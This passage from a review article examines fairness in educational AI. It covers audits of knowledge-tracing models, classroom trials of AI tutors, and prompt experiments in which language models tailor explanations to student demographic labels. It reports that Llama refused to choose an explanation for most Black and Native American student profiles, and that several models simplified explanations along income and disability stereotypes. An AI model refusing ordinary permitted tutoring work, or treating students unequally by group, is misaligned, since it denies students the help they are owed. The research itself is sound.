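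A third study of Bayesian models, *Improving Model Fairness with Time-Augmented Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Barrett, Day and Gal, 2024), did find bias by income, and also by gender. The researchers suspect that the cause is the slip parameter, which ignores how fast a student answers, so a wrong answer after five seconds counts as heavily as one after five minutes. They report that their modified model, which accounts for speed, is significantly fairer and performs equally well.

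*An exploration of bias and fairness in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Day, 2023), an undergraduate report, details one version of the same idea. It used answers by 12- and 13-year-olds on Eedi, an online platform of multiple-choice maths questions for schools. Students eligible for income support gave a larger share of fast answers, and their accuracy fell further behind other students' when they answered fast. Day suspected that they had less time and quiet for homework. The modified model multiplied the slip probability by 2.5 for answers given in under a minute, by 1.5 for those that took one to two minutes, and by 0.5 for slower ones. A slip probability of 0.15 would become 0.375 for an answer given in under a minute, so a mistake made that quickly would lower the mastery estimate less.

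Day then compared students who had answered at least three questions in a row correctly on a topic. Under the ordinary model, the average mastery estimate of students without income support was 1.32 times that of students with it. Under the modified model, the ratio fell to 1.18. For students who had answered ten in a row correctly, it fell from 1.10 to 1.06.

The evidence that speed was responsible is weaker than it looks, because the modified model also replaced each topic's own parameters with averages over all topics, and Day notes that this change alone improved fairness. The modified model also rated students higher in general, which pushes ratios like these towards 1 whatever the cause. When Day counted only ten right answers in a row as mastery, the model's squared error rose from 0.195 to 0.242. Still, answer speed is the right kind of variable to try, because it describes what a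 student did on a particular question.

### Four deep models on 15.9 million answers

The deep models that followed Bayesian knowledge tracing received little of this scrutiny until *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them. DKT is the recurrent network described earlier, DKVMN adds a separate memory for each concept, and SAKT and AKT use attention, which weighs each past answer by its relevance to the next question. Dang and colleagues write that such models have replaced the Bayesian method in practice. Two years earlier, however, Zambrano and colleagues wrote that that method was still the most widely used in tutoring systems, so it is unclear how many students the newer models affect.

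The main dataset was again Eedi, this time with 15.9 million answers from 118,971 students. Its income label marks students eligible for free school meals or for the pupil premium, extra funding that British schools receive for poorer children. All four models predicted these students' answers less accurately. ABROCA was 0.018 for DKT, DKVMN and SAKT and 0.023 for AKT. None of 200 shuffles of the labels produced an ABROCA as large for any model.

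The gaps in AUC matched the ABROCA values to three decimal places, so the ROC curves must have crossed very little, if at all, and a plain comparison of AUCs would have given the same result. The gap is far too small for a study of ordinary size to detect, but this test set alone held more than 250,000 answers from students on free school meals.

AKT was the most accurate model and the most unequal, with an overall AUC of 0.807 against 0.757 to 0.765 for the others. It learns a difficulty for each question, while the other models treat all questions on a skill alike. When Dang and colleagues removed only this component, AUC fell to 0.766 and ABROCA to 0.018, about the same as in the other models. Retraining the full model from different random starting points changed its ABROCA by no more than 0.0003. Question difficulty therefore seems to be the source of both AKT's higher accuracy and its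 greater inequality.

Overall AUC rose by more than four points with AKT while the gap grew by half a point, so students on free school meals very probably got better predictions from AKT than from the older models, though they gained less than other students. Dang and colleagues' conclusion that disadvantaged students "pay part of the bill" for AKT's accuracy therefore seems too strong. Kizilcec and Lee call this pattern a widening gap, and note that most observers would find it less fair than an equal gain for everybody. A school might still prefer AKT to the older model.

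Gender made almost no difference on Eedi, with ABROCA values of 0.002 to 0.004. In the second dataset, which covers 19,822 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, the models predicted women's results less accurately than men's, with ABROCA values of 0.015 to 0.019. Living in a deprived area made no significant difference there. The whole audit included 44 tests, so about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Dang and colleagues therefore corrected for multiple tests, and the gender gap remained significant in three of the four models.

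Even this result depended on what counted as a right answer. The Open University records are marks out of 100, and the audit had to turn them into successes and failures:

| Mark needed for success | ABROCA by gender | ABROCA by area deprivation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (the official pass mark) | 0.032–0.039, significant | 0.032–0.039, significant |
| 60 | 0.007–0.014, not significant | not reported |
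| 70 (the audit's main choice) | 0.015–0.019, significant | 0.004–0.005, not significant |

An auditor could have reported any of three conclusions from the same records. The results at a mark of 40 are the least reliable, because about 96% of submissions reach it, leaving only about 1,100 failures in the test data, and some of the p-values were as high as 0.045 before any correction. The Open University records also provide less evidence about tutors than the Eedi records do, because they are coursework marks with seven or eight predictions per student.

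As with MATHia, some skills had larger gaps than the average. Dang and colleagues calculated AKT's ABROCA by income for 195 skills on Eedi and found a median of 0.029 and a maximum of 0.122. Samples for single skills are small, and randomly shuffling the income labels still gave a median of 0.018. After correction, 39 of the 195 skills showed a significant gap. Dang and colleagues call 39 an upper bound because, for single skills, they shuffled labels across answers instead of students. This treats a hundred answers from one student as independent evidence, which makes chance gaps look less likely than they are.

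### Two remedies that left the gap in place

Dang and colleagues tried reweighting and also adversarial debiasing. The second method adds a small network, the adversary, which learns to predict a student's group from the learner model's internal state. The learner model meanwhile trains to predict answers well and to make the adversary fail. In effect it minimises

$$L_{\text{answers}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{group}},$$

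where each $L$ is a prediction error and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training punishes a state that reveals the group. On Eedi, with $\lambda$ at 1, the results for income were as follows.

| Model | ABROCA, ordinary training | After reweighting | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| DKVMN | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| SAKT | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| AKT | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

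Adversarial training also lowered each model's AUC by between 0.4 and 0.7 points. It appeared to work only for AKT and gender at the Open University, where ABROCA fell from 0.019 to 0.004, but that fall was not statistically significant and AUC dropped from 0.839 to 0.711 in the same run. This is the "geometric transform" problem again, since a model that predicts badly for everybody has less room to differ between groups. Weaker settings of $\lambda$ barely changed ABROCA or AUC.

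These are only two of many possible remedies. For example, Dang and colleagues did not test separate thresholds for each group, which would change the tutor's decisions directly but also require data on each student's group.

### Predicting a group worse and encoding the group

A model can treat a group worse without encoding who belongs to it, although adversarial debiasing assumes that this encoding is the cause. For example, if students on free school meals more often answer on a shared phone in a noisy room, their answers will be more erratic, and any model will predict them less accurately even if it encodes nothing about income. A model could also clearly encode gender and still predict boys' and girls' answers with the same accuracy.

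Some trace of a student's group in skill estimates is almost unavoidable. In the Eedi test data, students on free school meals got 52.9% of questions right and other students 60.0%, so even an accurate skill estimate makes it slightly easier to guess who gets free meals. A model would be stereotyping if it lowered a student's estimate because of the group, by more than the student's own answers justify. A deep model might do this without any group label, since the topics and questions a school assigns could reveal which school it is. Dang and colleagues suggest that AKT's larger gaps may have a similar cause, with its question difficulties absorbing differences in which questions each group sees, but they did not test this.

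The adversary also serves as a probe, a tool for finding out what information a network's internal state contains. With $\lambda$ at 1, it did no better than guessing from how common each group is. But the learner model had been trained to make group membership hard for the adversary to predict, so this result doesn't show how much group information the same model would contain after ordinary training, which is the version a company would normally use. The result therefore doesn't support the word "already" in Dang and colleagues' inference that the models' internal states "already carry little group signal" that the probe could recover.

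A probe may also fail because it is too weak to detect information that is there. To check this, Dang and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.1, so that training put less pressure on the model to hide the group. The probe then predicted gender from DKT better than uninformed guessing, with an error of 0.666 against 0.692, roughly equivalent to guessing gender correctly 62% of the time. It also beat uninformed guessing on SAKT, at least midway through training, but not on AKT. So the probe can detect gender, and at least two of the models carried some information about it. But they ran this check only on the Open University data. There is no equivalent for income on Eedi, where the main gap is, or for AKT, where that gap is largest.

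In a direct test, an auditor would freeze each model after ordinary training, train a new probe to predict students' group from the model's internal states, and test it on students left out of the probe's training. The auditor would then compare it with a probe given only each student's record of right and wrong answers. If the first probe did no better, the model would hold no more readable information about the group than the student's performance does. If it did better, the model still might not use that information. To find out, the auditor would have to alter the information in the internal states and check whether the mastery estimates change.

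In the audit, suppressing the information the adversary could detect did not shrink the income gap, so the gap probably doesn't depend on that information. Dang and colleagues think noisier or sparser data is a more likely cause. Students on free school meals had shorter records, with 148 test answers each, compared with 180 for other students. *Fair When Sparse, Accurate When Rich* treats record length as a fairness question in its own right and examines whether models predict as well for new students as for those with long records. If sparse data is the cause, the problem is misfit, and removing group information will not solve it.

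### Removing background from proficiency estimates

Research on cognitive diagnosis has gone further in trying to remove group information. Cognitive diagnosis is closely related to knowledge tracing and estimates a student's proficiency in each concept from a set of answers. *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis* (2024) describes two approaches. The first uses an adversary to remove all sensitive information from the student's profile. FairLISA (2023) does this even when many students have no group label, as Dang and colleagues explain. The second approach removes only the "shortcuts" from a sensitive attribute to the proficiency estimate and keeps any other information the attribute provides.

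Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue for the narrower approach in *Path-Specific Causal Reasoning for Fairness-aware Cognitive Diagnosis*. They consider adversarial removal too coarse because it discards useful information along with sensitive information. Using data from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, they compared how often students answered correctly with how often two neural models predicted they would. Neither model received family wealth or country as an input. The last row shows the first model after Zhang and colleagues' correction.

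| | Poor | Wealthy | Brazil | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share of right answers | 47.4% | 64.3% | 38.9% | 55.2% |
| Predicted by NCD | 51.4% | 67.9% | 32.9% | 59.1% |
| Predicted by KaNCD | 47.8% | 66.4% | 30.3% | 56.5% |
| Predicted by corrected NCD | 55.5% | 61.6% | 33.2% | 58.2% |

Zhang and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the models inferred students' backgrounds from their answers and used them in prediction. The wealth figures hardly support this, since NCD predicted a gap of 16.5 points between poor and wealthy students and the real gap was 17. The country figures support it better, since both models predicted a gap of 26 points when the real gap was 16. But a model could also make inaccurate predictions for a whole country because it fits that country's answers poorly, so this too is evidence of unequal prediction and not of encoding.

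The correction cut the predicted wealth gap to 6 points, much less than the real gap. It lowered the predictions for wealthy students by about 6 points and raised those for poor students by about 4, although NCD had already overrated poor students. The corrected model overrates them by 8 points. A tutor using those estimates would tend to move poor students on before they were ready, even though the result may look fair in a table. The predictions for Brazil barely improved.

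Their method also keeps some facts about a student's home, such as the number of books and tablets and whether there is an internet connection, on the grounds that these things help students learn. Zhang and colleagues report that these facts correlate strongly with wealth. A tablet may well help a child learn fractions, but owning one isn't evidence that the child has learned them. A tutor that raised its estimate of a student's knowledge because the student owned a tablet would be judging the student by background, even with the wealth variable removed.

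### Accuracy gaps are not learning losses

None of these audits measured what students learned. A gap of 0.02 in AUC might give poorer students many wasted exercises, or have no effect if the extra errors fall far from the tutor's decision threshold. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal learning either, as Tschiatschek and colleagues showed with a model that looked fair but taught one group far less. Dang and colleagues say they can't claim any harm to students without studying the decisions that follow from the predictions. The researchers also fitted the models themselves, so their results apply to a type of model fitted to a platform's records. The product students used may have had different settings.

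Missing labels and small groups also limit the audits. About 71% of Eedi students have no income label, and those who do have one are not a random sample. In the test data, students with a label averaged 172 answers each, and those without one averaged fewer than 120. Nobody can tell from these records whether the income gap is larger or smaller among unlabelled students. In MATHia's district the labels were nearly complete, but only 4 students were Native American and only 7 were recorded as non-binary, too few for any test. Stinar and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating reading ability from behaviour in the tutor, which works for every student. However, this estimate can't separate a fluent reader of Spanish who is new to English from a native English speaker who struggles to read, although the two need different help.

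## Trials with students: outcomes by group and by what the tutor adapted to

The surest way to find out whether a tutor helps some students more than others is to give it to a randomly chosen half of them and test everyone later. Few researchers have done this with LLM tutors. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a collection of more than 800 papers on AI in schools, as of October 2025, and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the 20 was a high-quality study of American school students, and they had hardly examined equity. Several large trials have appeared since.

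Most of these trials report effects in standard deviations (SD) of students' scores. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

### Older tutors and students who start behind

Intelligent tutoring systems respond mainly to students' answers. Trials of maths practice software usually find average gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD, according to *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026). *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (Pane, Griffin and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of the Cognitive Tutor in seven states, which found no gain in the first year. The second-year gain would lift the median student by about eight percentile points, but it was statistically significant only in high schools. Averages like these don't show which students gained.

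Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, report a trial of the ASSISTments homework system with 2,850 seventh-graders in 43 schools in Maine. Some schools used ASSISTments, which provides hints and immediate feedback, and the others kept their usual homework. Scores rose with ASSISTments, and students with low earlier maths scores gained most. The system also gives teachers a summary of their students' work, so part of the extra gain may have come from the teachers.

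ALEKS, another maths program, works out which topics a student is ready to learn next. In *Intelligent Tutoring Systems Work as a Math Gap Reducer*, Huang, Craig and colleagues (2016) compared it with teacher-led sessions in an after-school programme for sixth-graders and reported that gaps between ethnic groups were smaller with the software.

A tutor that adapts only to skill can therefore narrow gaps between groups. If it helps weaker students most, and poorer students start with lower scores on average, poorer students will gain more even though the program has no information about income. *The Neglected 15%* applies similar reasoning to disability. It builds on earlier findings that students with less prior knowledge gain more from human tutors combined with AI, and reports positive effects for students with disabilities in two urban, low-income middle schools. However, this was a quasi-experiment,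 without full random assignment. Weaker students also do not always gain more. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of the Khan Academy website in which weaker students seemed to learn less per hour of practice.

### Khanmigo in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low also ran a randomised trial of an LLM tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual sessions, many of which also used maths software. Khan Academy chose exercises based on each student's skill, as measured by their latest test scores. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers.

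The program raised scores by about 0.04 SD per term. The table shows the difference between each group's gain and that of other students, plus or minus two standard errors.

| Group | Difference in gain per term (SD) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | +0.021 | −0.02 to +0.06 |
| Black students | −0.008 | −0.05 to +0.04 |
| Hispanic students | −0.004 | −0.05 to +0.04 |
| Students eligible for free or reduced-price meals | +0.005 | −0.04 to +0.05 |
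| Students in special education | +0.002 | −0.06 to +0.06 |

None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. That is encouraging, but the ranges are wide compared with the average gain of 0.04. The result for Black students is consistent with no gain and with nearly twice the gain of other students. The average is more useful evidence about disadvantaged students, because nearly half of the sample was Black and about two thirds qualified for free or reduced-price meals.

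The trial provides little evidence about how Khanmigo itself treated different students, because they rarely talked to it. The median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of all messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Even if Khanmigo's replies had been biased, most students would have seen few of them. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gains mainly to practice.

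### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

A University of Maryland trial had a much worse result. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would add an AI study assistant to the course website. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and drew on course materials the instructor selected.

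Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant. A drop of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Participation in online activities such as quizzes, assignments and discussions was 0.90 SD lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.27 SD lower. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a drop of 0.29 SD, significant only at the 10% level. Grades fell more than twice as much for first-generation students, the first in their families to attend college, as for other students.

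Tutoring seems unlikely to have caused losses this large. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those users had only one session. If the whole loss of 0.27 SD came from the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by an average of 1.8 SD, enough to take an average student to the 4th percentile. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in its tutoring mode. The others had it in the default mode, which gives answers directly.

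Bartanen suggests one could reasonably dismiss the findings for these reasons. That may go too far, since adding an assistant to a course could change how instructors teach or students study, even if few students open it. But only about 15 instructors were on each side, so chance differences in how strictly they graded or how much online work they set could explain much of the result.

The larger loss among first-generation students is poor evidence of stereotyping, because the assistant could not stereotype students who never opened it. Whatever reduced participation may have hurt first-generation students more, but this is a guess. The students who did use the assistant gave it little to adapt to. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work.

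### Middle schoolers in Arizona and a college in England

Liu released a second study in the same month, with a more hopeful result. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona, got access to Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The study was not a randomised trial, so students who used Goblins more may simply have been more motivated.

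The tutor appeared to engage English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to reach. Liu suspects this was because they could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher, and because the tutor spoke and understood seven languages, including Spanish. Replying in Spanish to a student who speaks Spanish adapts to something the student has done, whereas switching to Spanish because of a student's surname would be stereotyping.

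The company that makes the Goblins tutor reports that gains "held across grade, gender, ethnicity, and language", and that students who started in the bottom quarter grew nearly as much as those in the top quarter. These claims come from its own analysis of the district's data, in an article promoting the product. Even if they are accurate, the tutor may not have caused the gains, since a group's scores can grow over a school year for many other reasons.

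In England, the government plans to make AI tutoring tools available nationally from 2027. Its call to developers, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, estimates that the tools could benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. Under this plan, pupils' backgrounds would help decide who gets a tutor, but they need not influence what the tutor teaches. *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) quotes experts who describe the evidence on AI tutoring as "in its infancy".

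A British study published in December 2026 has added to their doubts. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. The education magazine Tes reports in *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) that the AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. The Chinese newspaper 中国科学报 reports in *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026) that the students came from one English college and were aged 16 or over. It adds that AI may have helped them keep trying at hard problems, but was worse than human teachers at helping them master those problems and at easing stress.

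This is a good reason not to replace human tutors, but many disadvantaged pupils don't have one. For them, an AI tutor should be compared with whatever help they get now. Results from one college also can't show whether poorer pupils would gain more or less than richer ones. The answer may depend on how schools use the tools. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, concludes that the effectiveness of AI-led tutoring depends as much on how teachers or parents integrate it as on the software.

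### Using background on purpose

The best case for a tutor that takes identity into account comes from studies that matched teaching to students' backgrounds. In *The Effects of Culturally Congruent Educational Technologies on Student Achievement*, Finkelstein, Yarzebinski and colleagues (2013) had children do science tasks with a virtual peer, an animated child on a screen. The peer could speak African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans grow up with, or the standard English of American classrooms. Children who spoke the dialect did best in science when the peer used it throughout.

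The study was small, but its result is plausible. A child who has to translate every sentence, or who takes the peer's speech as a sign that their own is wrong, has less attention left for science. The study also shows that treating every child the same is not necessarily neutral, because a tutor that always speaks standard English suits some children better than others.

However, the study does not support guessing a dialect from race. The researchers controlled how the peer spoke, so no software had to infer anything from a name or a photograph. The children who benefited spoke the dialect, and many Black children don't. A tutor could instead listen to how a child speaks, or ask which voice the child prefers. Dialect is still an identity cue, so a tutor that used it to choose a voice would need to keep it from affecting how difficult the science is.

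*Using Adaptive Learning Technologies to Personalize Instruction to Student Interests* (Walkington, 2013) tested adaptation to students' stated interests. In the study, 145 ninth-graders worked through a unit of the Cognitive Tutor. A random half got ordinary algebra story problems, and the rest got versions with the same mathematics set in contexts that matched their interests, such as sports, music or films. Students with matched problems worked faster and more accurately. The benefit was largest for writing equations from stories, and for students who were struggling. When everyone returned to ordinary problems, students who had received the matched ones still wrote equations more accurately.

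This is personalisation without stereotyping, because the students had said what interested them. Giving a student a basketball problem because of their name, rather than a stated interest in basketball, would be stereotyping. The approach also leaves the mathematics unchanged, so a wrong guess about a student's interests would do much less harm than a wrong guess about ability.

MATHia's developers tried adapting to reading skill. In *Rewriting Math Word Problems to Improve Learning Outcomes for Emerging Readers*, Almoubayyed, Bastoni and colleagues (2023) ran a trial with 12,374 students to test whether clearer wording helped. As in Stinar and colleagues' audit, the researchers used students' behaviour in the program to identify likely emerging readers. They needed this estimate only to compare results, since they could give clearer wording to any student.

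Later work by the same company found that making maths problems easier to read does not always make them easier to solve. Norberg and colleagues (2024), in *Rewriting Content with GPT-4 to Support Emerging Readers in Adaptive Mathematics Software*, used a language model to rewrite the problems. The rewritten problems scored better on standard measures of readability, and students were generally more likely to reach mastery with them. But the benefit did not appear in every area of the course, and error rates rose in some areas and fell in others. So even when a tutor adapts to a relevant skill, someone has to check that the change helps. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the "learning disability" label led to simpler vocabulary without any such check.

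### Learning styles, and a test for any kind of matching

Many teachers and software designers have believed that "visual learners" need pictures and "auditory learners" need speech. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, explained what it would take to show this. A study would sort students by style, randomly assign students of each style to different teaching methods, and give everybody the same test. Write $Y_{A,1}$ for the average score of type A students taught with method 1, and so on. Matching is justified only if

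$$Y_{A,1} > Y_{A,2} \quad \text{and} \quad Y_{B,2} > Y_{B,1}.$$

If method 1 is better for both types, the school should use it for everyone instead of sorting students. Pashler and colleagues found very few studies with a suitable design, and several of those contradicted the theory. Rogowsky, Calhoun and Tallal (2015) then ran such a test in *Matching Learning Style to Instructional Method*, giving adults the same text as an audiobook or on a screen. People did not understand significantly more when the format matched their preference, whether they preferred listening or reading.

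Matching teaching to learning styles did not improve learning, even though students often described their own style sincerely, so a stated preference does not guarantee that matching will help. Walkington's result is better evidence because the study measured performance, including after the matching had stopped.

The same test applies to groups. A designer who wants to give Hispanic students more comments on grammar and White students more comments on argument would have to show that each group learns more from the feedback chosen for it than from the other kind. That difference might come from the students' current writing, which the tutor can read, so the designer would also have to show that the pattern holds among students who write equally well and make the same mistakes. None of the trials described here comes close to showing this.

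A similar but less demanding test applies to matching a virtual peer's dialect to the child's. Matching would be necessary only if children who speak standard English learned less from a peer who speaks African American English. Otherwise, every child could have that peer.

### Isolating the effect of stereotyping

A group of students can gain less from a tutor for reasons unrelated to how the tutor treats them. Some students have no quiet place to work, and some have teachers who rarely assign the program. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study that found families with more resources are more likely to take up optional help. Students may also lack the prior knowledge needed to follow an explanation.

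Differences in practice time alone can produce a gap in gains between groups. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. At that rate, a group that practised for 14 hours would gain about 0.10 SD and a group that practised for 7 hours about 0.05 SD, even if the tutor treated them identically. Equal gains don't prove equal treatment either, because a tutor might give one group less demanding feedback while that group practises for longer, and the two effects could cancel out.

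To isolate stereotyping, a trial has to change only the information the tutor has about a student's group. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model, although its trial was not about identity. More than 6,000 middle schoolers in one Tennessee district used a maths platform called NUMI. The platform randomised whether each student had an AI tutor, which of two sets of topics they were given, and whether they had to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

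A week later, all students took a test on both sets of topics. Among students with the three-in-a-row rule, those with AI scored about 3 percentage points higher than those without it on the first exercise they had practised, but no higher on the equivalent exercise from the other set. The gain was only marginally significant, but the design rules out many other explanations. The platform was otherwise the same, and students who were simply better at maths should have done better on both exercises.

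A trial of stereotyping could give every student the same LLM tutor. For a random half, the tutor would receive only the student's work. For the other half, it would also receive the name and profile that a school platform normally supplies. Researchers would compare the two halves within each demographic group on a later test taken without AI. If Hispanic students learned less when the tutor received their profiles, the profiles would be the cause, because the two halves would not differ systematically in prior knowledge or access at home. To separate the effect of identity from the effect of better information about ability, the researchers would have to remove any fields that record skill, such as past test scores, or supply them for both halves.

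The trial would need to be large. If earlier scores explain 70% of the variation in later ones and researchers randomise students individually, they would need about 3,800 students from one group to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.05 SD in that group. To detect a difference of 0.05 SD between the profile's effects on two equally large groups, they would need about 15,000 students in total. Low use would raise these numbers, because students who ignore the tutor dilute any effect it has. The researchers should therefore keep the conversations and check whether the replies changed. A company that already sends profiles to its tutor could run this trial by withholding them for a random half of its students, without giving anyone a false label.

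## Experiments in which a language model is told who the student is

In a paired-prompt audit, researchers give a language model the same task twice, change only the description of the student, and compare the replies. They can then see whether a profile changes what the tutor writes. This is much faster than running a trial that withholds profiles from a tutor, which needs thousands of students and a test at the end.

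Unlike Hispanic and White students in school records, the two prompts differ in nothing but a few words. For $N$ essays, the average effect of the label is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(\text{Hispanic}) - Y_i(\text{White})\right]$$

where $Y_i$ is any measurement of the feedback on essay $i$, such as the number of comments about evidence.

A human marker can rarely mark the same essay under two descriptions of the student, because the marker would recognise it the second time. Education Next (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers assessed a second-grader's account of his weekend. Some read a version with the name Dashawn and others an otherwise identical version with the name Connor. The experiment used names because stating the boy's race openly might have made the teachers suspicious. A language model keeps nothing from one separate request to the next,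 so it can mark the same essay under every description.

If the replies differ by more than chance, the label caused the difference. Many models pick each word partly at random, so even identical prompts can produce different replies. Researchers can reduce this variation by averaging over many essays or turning the randomness down. An audit can show that a label changes the model's text, but not why the model reacts to it or whether students would learn less from the reply.

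### A student known only by a label

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) gave models a single fact about each student, such as "low-income" or "Hispanic". They tried 27 labels, covering race, sex or gender, disability, religion, national origin and income. They instructed the models to suit the material to the student "based on your estimation of their abilities and experience".

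The experiments covered nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1-preview from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, and Mistral Large 2. Only GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama were tested in every experiment.

In one task, the model chose among three or five ready-made explanations of a topic at different levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own explanation, and the researchers used readability formulas to estimate its American school grade level. The text scored at about grade 7 when they described the student as a child and about grade 20 when they described the student as an expert, so the measure does respond to real differences in level.

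In the writing task, all three main models followed common stereotypes about income, disability and national origin. For race, Gemini followed the stereotype, while GPT-4o and Llama showed mixed results. For sex and gender, Gemini and Llama went against the stereotype.

The choosing task often gave the opposite result. Gemini and Llama went against the stereotype for every kind of label. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for disabled students than for non-disabled ones, but wrote simpler explanations for them. A company that checks only which exercises its tutor assigns could therefore miss a bias in the tutor's explanations.

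Some differences were in the content. GPT-4o explained exchange rates to a low-income student by describing a swap of apples for oranges, and to a high-income student by referring to international business. All the models often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, although the prompt was in English. Llama refused to choose an explanation in more than 90% of cases for Black and Native American students, and in fewer than 20% for any other group. The researchers left these refusals out of their scores, although a student would probably prefer an overly easy explanation to none.

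### Two bias scores that hide the size of the gap

Weissburg and colleagues summarise their results with two scores. Write $F(s)$ for the average level that a model chose or wrote for students with label $s$. The researchers first standardise it within each kind of label, such as income:

$$Z(s) = \frac{F(s) - \text{mean of } F}{\text{standard deviation of } F}$$

For each kind of label, such as income or race, Mean Absolute Bias is the average of $|Z(s)|$ over the labels, and Maximum Difference Bias is the highest $Z(s)$ minus the lowest. Income had the highest Mean Absolute Bias, and income and disability had the highest Maximum Difference Bias. Race and gender had the lowest scores on both measures.

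As published, the formula does not measure how far apart the groups are. Suppose a model writes at grade 12.1 for one group and 12.0 for another. The mean is 12.05 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the two values of $Z$ are +1 and −1, and the scores are 1 and 2. The scores would be the same if the model wrote at grade 14 for one group and grade 8 for the other. With three or more groups the scores can vary, but only with the groups' relative spacing. Unless the researchers calculated the standard deviation in some other way, such as across individual explanations, their ranking of income above race does not reflect the size of the differences.

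The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since nearly all the statistical tests gave p-values below 0.001. Judging how large they are requires looking at the gaps in grade levels.

### Income, college and caste in grade levels

Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) report such gaps in *Compounding Disadvantage*. They built profiles of 100 Indian and 100 American students, each combining seven or eight attributes, including income, disability, type of college, and race or caste. Four models then chose or wrote explanations of maths and science problems for these students: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-32B-Instruct, and GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

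The table shows results for GPT-4o mini on questions from India's engineering entrance exam. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. A positive value means the model used more complex language for the first group.

| Comparison | Profiles | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| High income vs low income | Indian | 0.21 |
| High income vs low income | American | 0.30 |
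| Not disabled vs disabled | Indian | 0.25 |
| Not disabled vs disabled | American | 0.38 |
| Elite engineering institute (IIT) vs state college | Indian | 0.17 |
| Ivy League vs community college | American | 0.24 |
| General castes vs Scheduled Castes | Indian | 0.00 |
| Male vs non-binary | American | 0.12 (not significant) |

The gaps are modest. The income gaps correspond to about half a school year (0.43 grade levels for Indian students and 0.61 for American students), and the disability gap for American students corresponds to 0.76 grade levels.

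Income had a significant effect in all four models, with effect sizes (d) from 0.21 to 0.81. The 0.81 comes from an unusual set-up in which Qwen played the student and chose an explanation for itself. When models wrote explanations for the same maths problems, the largest effect was 0.42, from GPT-4o. The effect of disability was less consistent, because GPT-OSS 20B wrote more complex explanations for disabled Indian students than for others.

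Race, caste and gender made no significant difference in most conditions. There were exceptions. For example, GPT-4o gave simpler explanations of maths problems to students labelled "Hispanic (partial)" than to White students (d = 0.31). Students at historically Black colleges also got simpler explanations than Ivy League students (d = 0.28). But the gap was similar for community college students, so the models may have been reacting to prestige. To separate the effect of race from that of prestige, an auditor would have to compare historically Black colleges with other colleges of similar standing.

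These comparisons are weaker evidence than pairs of prompts that differ in only one attribute, because two groups of profiles can differ in other attributes as well. The significance tests also seem to treat every explanation as separate evidence, since a d of 0.17 could not be significant with only 26 profiles from the elite institutes and 24 from state colleges. All four models received the same profiles, so an accidental imbalance between the groups would affect the results for every model. However, Gupta and colleagues also changed one attribute at a time and found that the effects of income, college and disability went in the same directions, which resolves most of this concern.

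### Do disadvantages compound?

Gupta and colleagues report a gap of up to 2.55 grade levels between the most and least privileged profiles. They argue that several disadvantages together lower the grade level by more than the sum of their separate effects.

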